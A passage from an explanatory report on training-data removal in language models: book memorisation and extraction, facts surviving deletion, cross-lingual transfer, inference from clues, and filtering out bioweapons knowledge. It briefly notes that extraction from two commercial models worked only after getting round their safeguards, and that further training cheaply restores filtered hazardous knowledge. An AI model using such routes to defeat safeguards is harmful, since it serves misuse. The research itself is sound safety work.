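A high score on this test doesn't mean that anyone can extract the book from the model, because the researchers supplied the correct text before each ending. But when they gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it produced a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page book.

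The most thoroughly memorised books are often popular ones, probably in part because the web has more copies and quotations of them. The seven largest models, which came from several companies, had all memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both parts contain famous lines that many websites quote. If a developer deleted only the novel's file from the training data, the model would probably still memorise those lines.

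Companies that sell access to their models try to stop them from reproducing books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, in two cases only after getting round the safeguards. The best run for each model recovered the following share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, counting only long, nearly exact stretches:

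| Model | Developer | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure is weak evidence of what its weights contain. The researchers also used different settings for each model and warn against ranking the companies by these results. *Harry Potter* was again unusual, since most attempts on the eleven in-copyright books they tried recovered 10% or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of two of them.

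*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books after a little further training. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the measurement is invalid. It counted matches as short as five words, when the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. It also pooled matches from 100 attempts at every excerpt, and each prompt contained a detailed summary of the excerpt, so a model could produce some five-word matches by rearranging words from the summary.

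For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reported that the model had memorised between 20% and 51% of the book, although no single attempt had matched its excerpt for more than 20 words. The paper did not include the same test on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how much of the score was coincidence. Cooper co-wrote both book studies described above and so has a stake in their stricter standard, but these objections don't depend on that. The paper did find some genuine memorisation, including one exact stretch of about 460 words, but its headline percentages are not a reliable guide to how much of a book a model holds.

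Users may be unable to extract much of what a model has memorised of a book. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* compared Llama 3.1 70B's probabilities for *The Da Vinci Code* with its probabilities for a later book by the same author. About 68% of *The Da Vinci Code* had a higher probability than any of the later book's own prose, but only about 12% was likely to be reproduced word for word within 100,000 attempts at each passage. The memorised share was 53% for *The Hunger Games*, 31% for Coates's book and practically zero for a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. The gap between what is memorised and what can be extracted matters to courts deciding whether a model itself counts as a copy of a book.

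### Searching beyond the named files

A developer who wants to remove a document's wording has to look for several kinds of text besides the file itself. Reposted copies are the easiest to find, if the search allows for small changes. To find copies of the article about the *Marguerite*, the developer would have to compare texts by how many edits separate them, or at least search for shared runs much shorter than the article. Runs of ten tokens worked well in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but the best length could differ for another corpus.

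Quotations are harder, because the document around them may have nothing else in common with the deleted one. The two paragraphs that a rival newspaper quoted from the engineer's interview could also appear in a textbook on marine safety or a comment on a forum. The developer would have to decide whether to delete the whole textbook or just those paragraphs. The more often a sentence is quoted, the more likely a model is to learn it from other documents, and the most quoted sentences may well be the ones that prompted the deletion request.

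Templates need a separate search. If the newspaper opens every accident report with the same three sentences, changing only the names of the ship and the harbour, a model can complete the opening of the *Marguerite* report without having been trained on it. Deleting all the other accident reports to prevent this would make little sense, because the opening contains almost nothing specific to the *Marguerite*.

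If the retrained model, when tested, completes a long and distinctive passage from the deleted article, the corpus probably contains another copy that the search missed. The developer can then search for that passage and train again. A retrained model may still produce the words, as Liu and colleagues' models did, so a developer who has promised that certain words will never appear also needs to filter the model's output.

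## Can a model know the facts in documents that were removed?

A model that can't reproduce a deleted article may still answer questions about it correctly. Another document may state the same fact, or the model may infer it from the remaining documents or guess. The difference matters to a developer because finding and deleting other documents that state the fact won't stop the model from guessing it correctly.

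### Unique, inferred and shared facts

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, sort facts by what happens when a developer trains a model without the document that states them. They measure whether a model knows a fact by its truth ratio:

truth ratio = P(correct answer) / average P(wrong answers)

The wrong answers are plausible, and each probability is adjusted for the answer's length. A model counts as knowing the fact if the ratio is above 1.

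Shared facts, as before, are those that other documents also state. A fact with only one source is unique if a model retrained without that source scores below 1, and inferred if the retrained model still scores above 1. With invented figures, the three facts from the article about the *Marguerite* might fare like this:

| Fact in the article | Other evidence in the corpus | Ratio with the article | Ratio without it | Kind |
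|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry struck the pier | Coastguard register, two newspapers | 8 | 7.8 | Shared |
| It was out of service until May | Timetable with no earlier sailings | 6 | 2 | Inferred |
| The engineer warned the owners twice | None | 5 | 0.4 | Unique |

Ghosal and colleagues tried this on a model with a billion weights, trained on about six million Wikipedia articles. A model trained without a particular article could still predict some facts that they had found only in that article. They call these facts "inferred", however the model came to predict them. Their software searches for sentences with similar meanings, and it may have missed another article that stated the fact in different words.

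The threshold is also easy to meet. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 and three wrong answers 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the truth ratio is 1.5, even though one wrong answer has a higher probability than the correct one. The category is still useful, because *DUSK* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, divides knowledge only into shared and unique and has no category for a fact that a model could work out from other documents.

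### Four routes to a removed fact

Suppose a retrained model correctly answers that the *Marguerite* was out of service until May. It could have arrived at this answer in at least four ways, and each needs a different test.

| Route | Where "May" might come from | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | A forum post says the ferry "came back in May" | Remove every passage about the ferry, under all its names, and retrain |
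| Transfer between languages | A Norwegian newspaper reported the repairs | Remove the fact from one language only, then compare facts the model knows in the other language with facts it doesn't |
| Deduction | The timetable lists no earlier sailings | Remove the timetable too, or train a model on the clues alone |
| Lucky guess | Ferries often return for the summer season | Offer wrong answers that are just as plausible, or ask the same question about other ferries |

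Experiments rarely isolate one route completely. If a filter misses a nickname, for instance, paraphrases that use it stay in the corpus, and a model that learned a fact from them can appear to have deduced it.

### Removing the sentences that state a fact

Many researchers treat a fact as a link between two names, such as Paris and France, and look for text that contains both. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model depends on such text. They found when in training two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, each began to answer particular questions correctly. They then went back to a copy of the model saved before that point, replaced the documents containing both names with unrelated ones, and repeated that stretch of training.

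The models still learned many of the facts. Their accuracy was 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points higher than if they had always given the most common answer to that type of question. The models stopped learning the facts entirely only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either name. This meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents, whereas at most 5% contained both names. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case, so the replacements had not simply made the models worse overall.

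The models had already trained on earlier documents that nobody filtered, so these figures don't measure how many deleted facts survived. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that those documents may have helped the models answer, as may chains of facts spread across several documents. Their filter also matched many documents that didn't state the fact in question. A document can mention Paris and France without saying that one is the capital of the other, and only a fraction of the matched documents contained the answer.

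Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, avoided the problem of earlier documents by training their models from scratch. They trained one pair of models on Wikipedia and another on Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and freely licensed text. One model in each pair used the full corpus, and for the other, the researchers removed every sentence containing both names in any fact the full model had learned. They also removed sentences containing just one of the names, unless that name appeared at least 30,000 times. A model got credit for a fact only if it ranked the correct answer first in three differently worded versions of a question.

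The models trained on the full corpora learned only about a fifth of the facts that at least ten sentences supported, or roughly 113 of 601 for Common Corpus and 660 of 3,221 for Wikipedia. The model trained on filtered Common Corpus text failed to learn 52 of those 113 facts (around 46%), and the one trained on filtered Wikipedia text failed to learn 261 of those 660 (around 40%).

Overall accuracy fell by only 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points, because the filtered models also got some questions right that the full models had got wrong. The figures imply about 30 such gains for Common Corpus and 160 for Wikipedia. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to interference between answers. If a filter removes most mentions of Warsaw, the model becomes less likely to name Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic and can answer Prague instead, without having learned anything new about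 Prague.

They suggest several reasons why so many facts survived. The filter may have missed some nicknames and other variants. Frequent names stayed in the corpus, so a model could learn that "Paris" is often a good answer to questions about capitals. It could also apply what it had learned about related facts.

The researchers also used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence affected an answer. Among the ten sentences rated most influential for each fact in the Wikipedia model, 66% contained only one of the two names and 19% contained both. This fits the idea that models rely partly on general associations. It is weaker evidence than retraining, because the study was designed to test whether influence functions work, and for facts they often missed the sentences the researchers were looking for.

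### From English into Persian

A fact removed in one language can also remain in another. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They continued training an English model on 60 billion tokens of Persian. They wrote test questions for 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, and removed different amounts of Persian text about them, leaving the English text unchanged. All the models had 572 million weights.

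Each question had five possible answers. In the hard version, the wrong answers were close to the right one. For a question about an Iranian poet's birthplace, for example, the wrong answers would all be Iranian cities. The table gives Persian accuracy on this version, first for all 500 facts and then for only the facts that the same model got wrong in English.

| Persian training text | All facts | Facts wrong in English |
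|---|---|---|
| None (English-only model) | 26.0% | 24.1% |
| Full corpus | 46.6% | 32.1% |
| Random sentences removed | 47.2% | 30.1% |
| Sentences naming both subject and object removed | 40.0% | 30.1% |
| All sentences naming the subject removed | 32.4% | 24.4% |
| Sentences naming the subject replaced with neutral ones | 28.0% | 19.7% |

The right-hand column is meant to exclude transfer from English, since a model is unlikely to carry over a fact it doesn't know in English. After sentences naming both Einstein and Princeton were removed, a model could still learn from a passage that named Einstein in one sentence and Princeton in the next. Oji and colleagues think this is why accuracy remained at 30.1%. Removing every sentence about the subject lowered it to 24.4%, almost exactly the score of the English-only model.

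That comparison is between 71 correct answers out of 236 and 59 out of 242, a difference that chance could easily produce. The results for all 500 facts are more convincing, since the model answered 200 correctly after the narrower removal and 162 after the broader one.

Removing all the sentences about the subjects also shrank the Persian corpus by 8.5%, which alone might have harmed the model. To check, the researchers made another corpus by randomly deleting a similar amount of text while keeping every sentence that mentioned a subject or object from the test. A model trained on this corpus reached 47.2% accuracy, slightly above the score for the full corpus. The missing facts, rather than the smaller amount of text, therefore caused the fall to 32.4%.

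Some knowledge transferred from English. After the broader removal, the model correctly answered 39.9% of the Persian questions whose answers it knew in English and 24.4% of the rest. Easier guessing can't explain most of this gap, because the English-only model scored nearly the same on both groups, 27.5% and 24.1%.

Transfer depended heavily on how often the English text mentioned the subject. The model did little better than guessing on subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions, but scored about 46% to 51% on those with between 100,000 and 10 million. Even on these subjects, it scored well below the model trained on the full Persian corpus. Removing an obscure person from only the Persian text may therefore work nearly as well as removing that person from both languages, at least with a model this small. English and Persian use different scripts, and transfer might be easier between languages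 such as English and Dutch.

The choice of wrong answers greatly affected how much transfer there appeared to be. For Iranian and other Persian-related subjects, the model scored 25.0% on the hard questions it could answer in English. When the researchers instead drew wrong answers at random from the answers to other questions of the same type, the score rose to 55.2%. With random wrong answers, a Persian name was often enough to identify the one Iranian city on the list.

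### Facts that no document states

In every experiment described so far, somebody had written the fact down. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn a fact that no training document stated. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". One of these places was Paris, but none of the training examples stated this.

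A single distance puts the unknown city on a circle around a known one. A second distance narrows this to at most two points, and a third usually shows which is correct. The model had to combine such distances from thousands of separate examples. The researchers added small errors to the distances so the model couldn't match them with memorised figures, and they used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away.

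When asked what City 50337 was, the trained models named the correct city 56% of the time on average. They could also use the answer, for instance to choose a typical food from the right country. They did this without writing out any reasoning.

A model that answered "Paris" to every question would sometimes be right by luck. To rule this out, Treutlein and colleagues also checked how often the models gave each correct answer when asked about one of the other places. The models gave an answer much more often when it matched the place in the question. The researchers then put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt of a model without the extra training, and it essentially failed to identify the cities. This suggests that the trained models worked out the locations during training, rather than from remembered examples when they were questioned.

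In other tasks, models trained only on inputs and outputs could often write down a simple rule that connected them, such as "add 14". Models trained on the results of coin flips had to tell whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Doing this with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. From the probabilities the models gave, the researchers could correctly identify which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had been trained on. The models did poorly when a task mixed two unnamed rules. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both.

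Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge in this way, because the inferences would be much more complicated. Those models are now old, so that conclusion is weak evidence about current ones. The clues in the experiment were also unusually easy to find, because the extra training consisted of almost nothing else. In an ordinary corpus, they would be scattered among billions of unrelated sentences. The models also already knew about Paris, and connecting a new name to a familiar city is easier than reconstructing a city that someone has removed from the corpus altogether.

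Later work has extended the finding to other kinds of inference. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) concerns models that use facts from earlier training to explain examples they see later. It also cites experiments in which models could describe a behaviour they had only been trained to display. The models drew these descriptions from patterns in the training examples, none of which stated the behaviour.

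Sometimes the inference takes only one step. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes an attempt to remove from a model the fact that Alexander Morten played for Wanderers F.C. The model's confidence in this fell sharply, but it retained the fact that he worked at the club, and an athlete who works at a football club probably plays for it. A separate model made this inference in the test, so the result shows that the remaining fact was enough to infer the removed one, but not that the altered model would have done so itself. A developer who wants to remove the fact would also have to deal with the facts that support it.

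### Models that stop at a certain date

Removing everything written after a certain year deletes much more text and allows a different test of inference. If a model trained only on older text works out a later discovery, it can't have learned the discovery from a document that described it. Asking a modern model to pretend it is 1913 is no substitute because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge.

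In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with about 7 billion weights, on books and records dated between 1700 and 1913. To teach it to follow instructions without introducing modern ideas, they composed its example answers almost entirely from words in the original passages. When asked about historical events, the model gave a correct year and explanation for at most 6.2% of those before its cut-off and 0.1% of those after it.

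That 0.1% came from leaks. The model had learned about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to journals and similar series that started before 1913. The library catalogue gave the year each series began, so later volumes passed the filter. They also report that Talkie, a larger model whose training text supposedly ended in 1930, correctly identified the US president in 1936. A researcher who didn't check for leaks might have mistaken that answer for a successful forecast.

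Low scores on later events don't prove that the filtering worked, because TypewriterLM also failed on most events its training texts could have covered. Talkie is a better test. According to its announcement, *Introducing talkie*, it has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens. The version trained to answer questions got 34.5% of the earlier events right by the strict standard and almost none of the later ones. But historical events are a poor test of deduction, since nobody could have worked out the date of the Civil Rights Act from books printed before 1931.

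Scientific discoveries are more suitable. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and testing whether it can arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes this test and cites a project called Machina Mirabilis as a recent attempt.

The developer of GPT-1900, a model trained on text from before 1900, gave it extra training on a related problem. The model had to reason about what was wrong with nineteenth-century physics, given observations the theory could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, reports that one version scored 0.58 on the developer's physics test and that a later version did better.

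This falls short of an independent discovery, because someone who knew the later physics chose the observations and told the model that they posed a problem. Luo and colleagues also point out that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers written by modern models, which could have carried later ideas into it. But GPT-1900 has only about 3 billion weights, so its failures don't show that a larger model couldn't make the same deduction.

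Keeping the modern model and hiding the names in the question takes less compute. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports such a test on an open OpenAI model with 20 billion weights. The model had to decide which of two explanations reinterpreted an existing theory, in three cases from the history of science and two that the researchers constructed. It was right 87% of the time with the original names and 48% with meaningless ones, where guessing would give 50%.

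The results only partly support the explanation that the model recalled the history and could not do the reasoning. It still got the relativity case right every time without the names, apparently because it recognised the formula. But hiding the names also cut its accuracy on the constructed cases from 83% to 25%. The model had no history to recall there, so the names must have given it some other clue, and hiding them may have made the reasoning itself harder.

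## Can a whole subject be kept out of a model by filtering its training data?

A fact can survive the deletion of its source because other documents support it. A developer worried about a dangerous subject can therefore try to delete everything about it from the corpus. In experiments with models of up to 7 billion weights, this made the models clearly worse at the subject and left them about as good at most other things. But anyone who has the weights can teach the model the subject with further training, and a filtered model can still use a text that somebody puts in its prompt.

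### How a subject filter works

To delete a subject, a developer needs some way to recognise it. Arcadius's officials had a similar problem in 398, when they had to identify forbidden books by their doctrine. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public account of a modern filter. Its subject was biological weapons, but the researchers measured models' knowledge of them indirectly, with a public multiple-choice test, WMDP-Bio. Experts wrote the test's questions about harmless knowledge that tends to accompany the dangerous kind. A high score is a warning sign, but doesn't show that a model could help anyone build a weapon.

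The filter has two stages, the first of which uses a list of keywords. The makers of the test had collected 24,453 scientific papers as examples of the unwanted knowledge, along with a larger set on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 of the unwanted papers and then check that each term was relevant. They dropped terms that were too common in the general papers, which left 6,178. A program then searched the corpus for documents containing at least two of these terms. This search takes little computation, and about 92% of documents passed without further inspection.

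The second stage is a classifier, a small model trained to sort text into categories. It scores each part of a flagged document, and the filter deletes the document if any part scores above a threshold. The researchers trained the classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles to train the classifier to detect the subject in those forms too.

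The researchers tested two filters. The simpler one, called "strong", deleted every document the keyword list flagged, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the documents from the main training stage, which used 500 billion tokens of web text, and 9.36% from a final stage of 50 billion tokens with more scientific writing. The "weak" filter was identical in the main stage but used the classifier in the final one, where it removed 4.96%. The researchers replaced the deleted documents with others that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had approved, so that the model still trained on plenty of science.

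Building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter, which used the classifier in both stages, took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. That figure counts arithmetic operations and understates the machine time filtering used. The filtering run occupied 80 chips for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours, while training a model took about 15,600. However, a developer only has to filter a corpus once to train several models on it.

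### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered text. A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, so they also used two harder versions. One leaves out 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. The other compares the probabilities the model gives to each answer, without showing it the options. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

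| Training text | WMDP-Bio, all questions | Without guessable questions | Options hidden | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing, or barely better, when the answer options were hidden. When the options were visible, filtering removed only 40% to 50% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The researchers suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions, such as ruling out implausible options, which would explain why the filtered models did better when they could compare the answers. But the version with hidden options was so hard that even the unfiltered model beat guessing by only 11 points, so that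 version could easily miss knowledge the filtered models still had.

Filtering reduced general knowledge only slightly. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, by 1.7 points, and the weak filter hardly changed it. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from a single reading test, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

### Teaching the subject back

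Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to undo their own filter. They trained the filtered models on the 24,453 papers for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly restored the knowledge in the models with added safeguards, but not in the filtered ones. This is good evidence that the filtered models had never learned most of the material, since unrelated training might otherwise have brought it back.

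Ten thousand steps is still not many. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can manage a hundred steps can probably manage thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting suitable training text, and note that the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to produce. That obstacle would be serious for knowledge that few people have written down, but much less so for knowledge in published papers.

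The researchers also had a language model rewrite the unwanted papers to contain false information, then mixed the results into the final training stage. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and often raised the models' test scores. They suspect that even false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Text supplied in the prompt

Filtering a subject out of the training data doesn't stop a model from reading about it afterwards. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the summary a question was based on, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. Filtering had removed facts about the subject without removing the general ability to find an answer in a passage.

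Filtering does not stop a model from using passages supplied in its prompt, which is its most important limit for any chatbot that can search the web. One of the comparison methods, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject after training, did stop models from using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a passage in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little when dangerous information is easy to find, because people could search for it themselves. That is true of a fact that anyone could look up and understand. It is less convincing when the sources are long, technical or scattered, since a model that can find, combine and explain them may be far more useful than a search engine.

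A company that runs its own model can also restrict which sources the model searches. It could even give approved scientists a database that other users can't reach, which would make the limit an advantage. But if the company can reliably block dangerous searches and answers, it needs the filter less. Filtering matters most for models with downloadable weights, because their developers can't monitor how they are used after release. But people who run those models can also connect them to any source they like.

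### Filtering passages inside documents

Deleting whole documents is a crude way to remove a subject. A ferry captain's memoir might contain only two paragraphs on how steering systems fail, and deleting the memoir would also remove everything else in it.

Short passages like these can teach a model a surprising amount. GPT-2 picked up basic French from the small amount of French in some of its English training documents. This is one reason Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping biology, as a harmless stand-in for separating dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge.

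The hard part is deciding which tokens are medical. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They found 600 features related to medicine in one of Google's Gemma models, and counted a token as medical if it activated at least two of them unusually strongly. Neighbouring tokens counted if they activated at least one, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would count and not only "catheter".

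Labelling an entire corpus this way would be too expensive, so the researchers labelled a sample and used it to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier considers the words on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They then trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, using two methods. Neither method trains the model to predict the medical tokens. The first leaves those tokens in the text, while the second replaces them with a placeholder so that the model never processes them.

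The researchers measured the damage by comparing amounts of computation:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, removing whole documents gave about a 30-fold slowdown, while replacing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models. The 7,000-fold figure needs some caution because it may depend on extending a trend line to models smaller than any in the experiment. If computation grew with the square of model size, as it does under the standard training recipe, the largest model used only about 900 times as much computation as the smallest.

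The tests of medical knowledge don't depend on that trend line, and they support the same conclusion. Filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. When answering health questions in their own words, the token-filtered models were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering harmed these answers less. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on subjects further from medicine. In a separate comparison of models with 521 million weights, token filtering reduced performance in biology less than document filtering did, for the same loss of performance in medicine.

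### Training against the removed text

Filtering leaves a pile of deleted documents that play no part in training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use some of them to train the model not to learn the subject. They first removed the most medical documents from a web corpus, up to 20% of its tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction, using documents from the most medical 5%. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are:

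ordinary step: new weights = weights − η × slope of the error on the remaining text

suppression step: new weights = weights + c × η × slope of the error on medical text

Here η sets the size of an ordinary step and c sets the strength of the suppression. A suppression step lowers the probability the model assigns to the next token of a medical document.

Glarou and Jaggi tested the filtering by training the finished models on medical papers until each one predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many tokens this took.

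| Weights in the model | Document filtering alone | Token filtering alone | Document filtering with suppression | Suppression compared with document filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 times |
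| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 times |

The improvement is large, but the starting point was very low. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of one book, and two million is perhaps twenty books, or 0.01% of the largest model's training text. These figures can't be compared directly with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because *Deep Ignorance* measured answers to exam questions. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style long before it can answer questions about them. On medical questions, the token-filtered models had caught up with the suppressed ones by the end of the further training, so suppression may offer less extra protection than the table suggests.

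Suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology, although its general performance hardly changed. At the largest size, the model's error on biology questions rose somewhat more than after document filtering alone. Suppression also worked without filtering, but less well, because ordinary training kept adding the medical knowledge that the suppression steps were meant to remove.

### Filtering by AI companies

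Anthropic tried filtering out text about a wider range of weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models on filtered and unfiltered text. The best filter reduced accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. Scores for general knowledge, ordinary science, prose and code showed no significant drop.

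A three-point reduction is modest, and the unfiltered model was not very good at the test. The failure of another filter is more informative. In a trial on artificial documents, the most accurate classifier was a large model that followed written instructions about what counted as harmful. When the researchers added it as a second check on a smaller classifier, the hazardous-knowledge score rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real web pages were too different from the artificial documents. A developer therefore has to judge a filter by training a model on the filtered text, as well as by how well the filter sorts a test set.

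Some companies also filter the text for models they release. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for hazardous weapons knowledge in a later model with downloadable weights, according to company documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of the biological models Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out data on many viruses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information, but leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

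Outsiders can rarely tell how well these filters work because companies publish few details about them. O'Brien and colleagues looked at several companies' public statements and found that none explained precisely what the company had removed, how much, or how it had tested the result. One researcher told Fortune that companies keep such details secret because of competition and copyright risks. Secrecy may also make a filter harder to evade.

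### Missed documents

A filter always misses some of what it is meant to remove. In tests on labelled documents, the *Deep Ignorance* keyword list caught about 98% of those on the unwanted subject, but it probably did worse on the web. Most of the test documents on that subject were papers of the kind used to make the list, or rewritten versions of those papers. The only web pages in the test were ones the list had already flagged, so the test could not measure how many web pages the list had missed.

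A filter that catches 98% of the documents on a subject would still miss 20,000 out of a million, nearly as many as the papers O'Brien and colleagues used to teach a model the subject they had filtered out. Those documents would have much less effect scattered through a huge corpus than in concentrated training. But more capable models may learn more from each document, so a few missed documents could matter more as models improve.

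Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabeled some tokens and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. To compensate, they lowered the threshold and deleted everything that might be medical. This can work if the remaining corpus is large enough to teach the model other subjects, but the most aggressive filters made the models worse at everything.

Developers can also make the model more tolerant of labelling mistakes. During training, they direct what it learns from labelled documents on the subject into a separate set of weights, which they later remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that documents the labels had missed also mainly changed these weights, and that the method beat filtering when the labels contained errors. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same advantage when only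 part of the relevant text was labelled. With complete labels, their method did about as well as filtering. These results are a good reason not to rely on filtering when a subject is hard to identify.

### Losing useful knowledge

Filters also delete harmless text. In the labelled set that included web pages, only 44% of the documents flagged by the *Deep Ignorance* keyword list were about the unwanted subject. In the final training stage, the classifier let through nearly half of the flagged documents. One of the keywords was "bioinformatics", the name of an entire field of research.

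The benchmark scores suggest that developers can remove many such documents without much harm to a model, but these tests mostly cover widely taught knowledge. A specialist might notice gaps that a college exam wouldn't reveal. A more accurate classifier also wouldn't help when knowledge is both useful and dangerous. The virology that a vaccine researcher needs could help someone else misuse a virus, so the developer has to decide who should have it.

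The separate weights that Roland and colleagues use would let a company train a single model, then switch off the part for virology in the public version and leave it on for approved laboratories. Filtering would require a separate training run for each combination of subjects. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that keeps all the knowledge in one model but trains it to answer hazardous questions only after a special marker, which the company's software inserts and users cannot. Both methods depend on users not having the full weights. If anyone could download the model, the developer would have to remove the separate weights before release, and the marker would offer little protection.

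### Small models and harmless subjects

Researchers test filtering on medicine or on harmless biology questions because teaching a model real weapons knowledge would be irresponsible. Training large models repeatedly is also expensive, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such experiments as prone to error and slow to produce results. The largest language models in the detailed public studies described here have about 7 billion weights, and the leading commercial models are far more capable.

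Medicine may be a poor stand-in for weapons. It is a huge subject that appears all over the web, so a filter has many documents to find, but each missed document matters little. Dangerous knowledge may be concentrated in fewer texts, which would make it easier to remove but each missed document more serious. Multiple-choice tests also can't measure practical laboratory skill.

The studies agree that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as models grow, at least within the range of sizes they cover. Rathi and Radford found this, as did Roland and colleagues with models of up to 5 billion weights and Maiwald and colleagues with protein models of up to 3 billion.

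Larger filtered models can know more about the subject than smaller ones even as the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens. In one of Maiwald and colleagues' tests on viral proteins, the filtered models gained about a third as much from greater size as the unfiltered ones did, so the gap grew although both improved. Safety depends on how much help a model can give, and a large filtered model could give more than a small unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from a handful in the prompt.

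Further training on the removed data restored the protein models' lost performance for less than $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models, but nobody has shown that yet.

### Facts and attitudes

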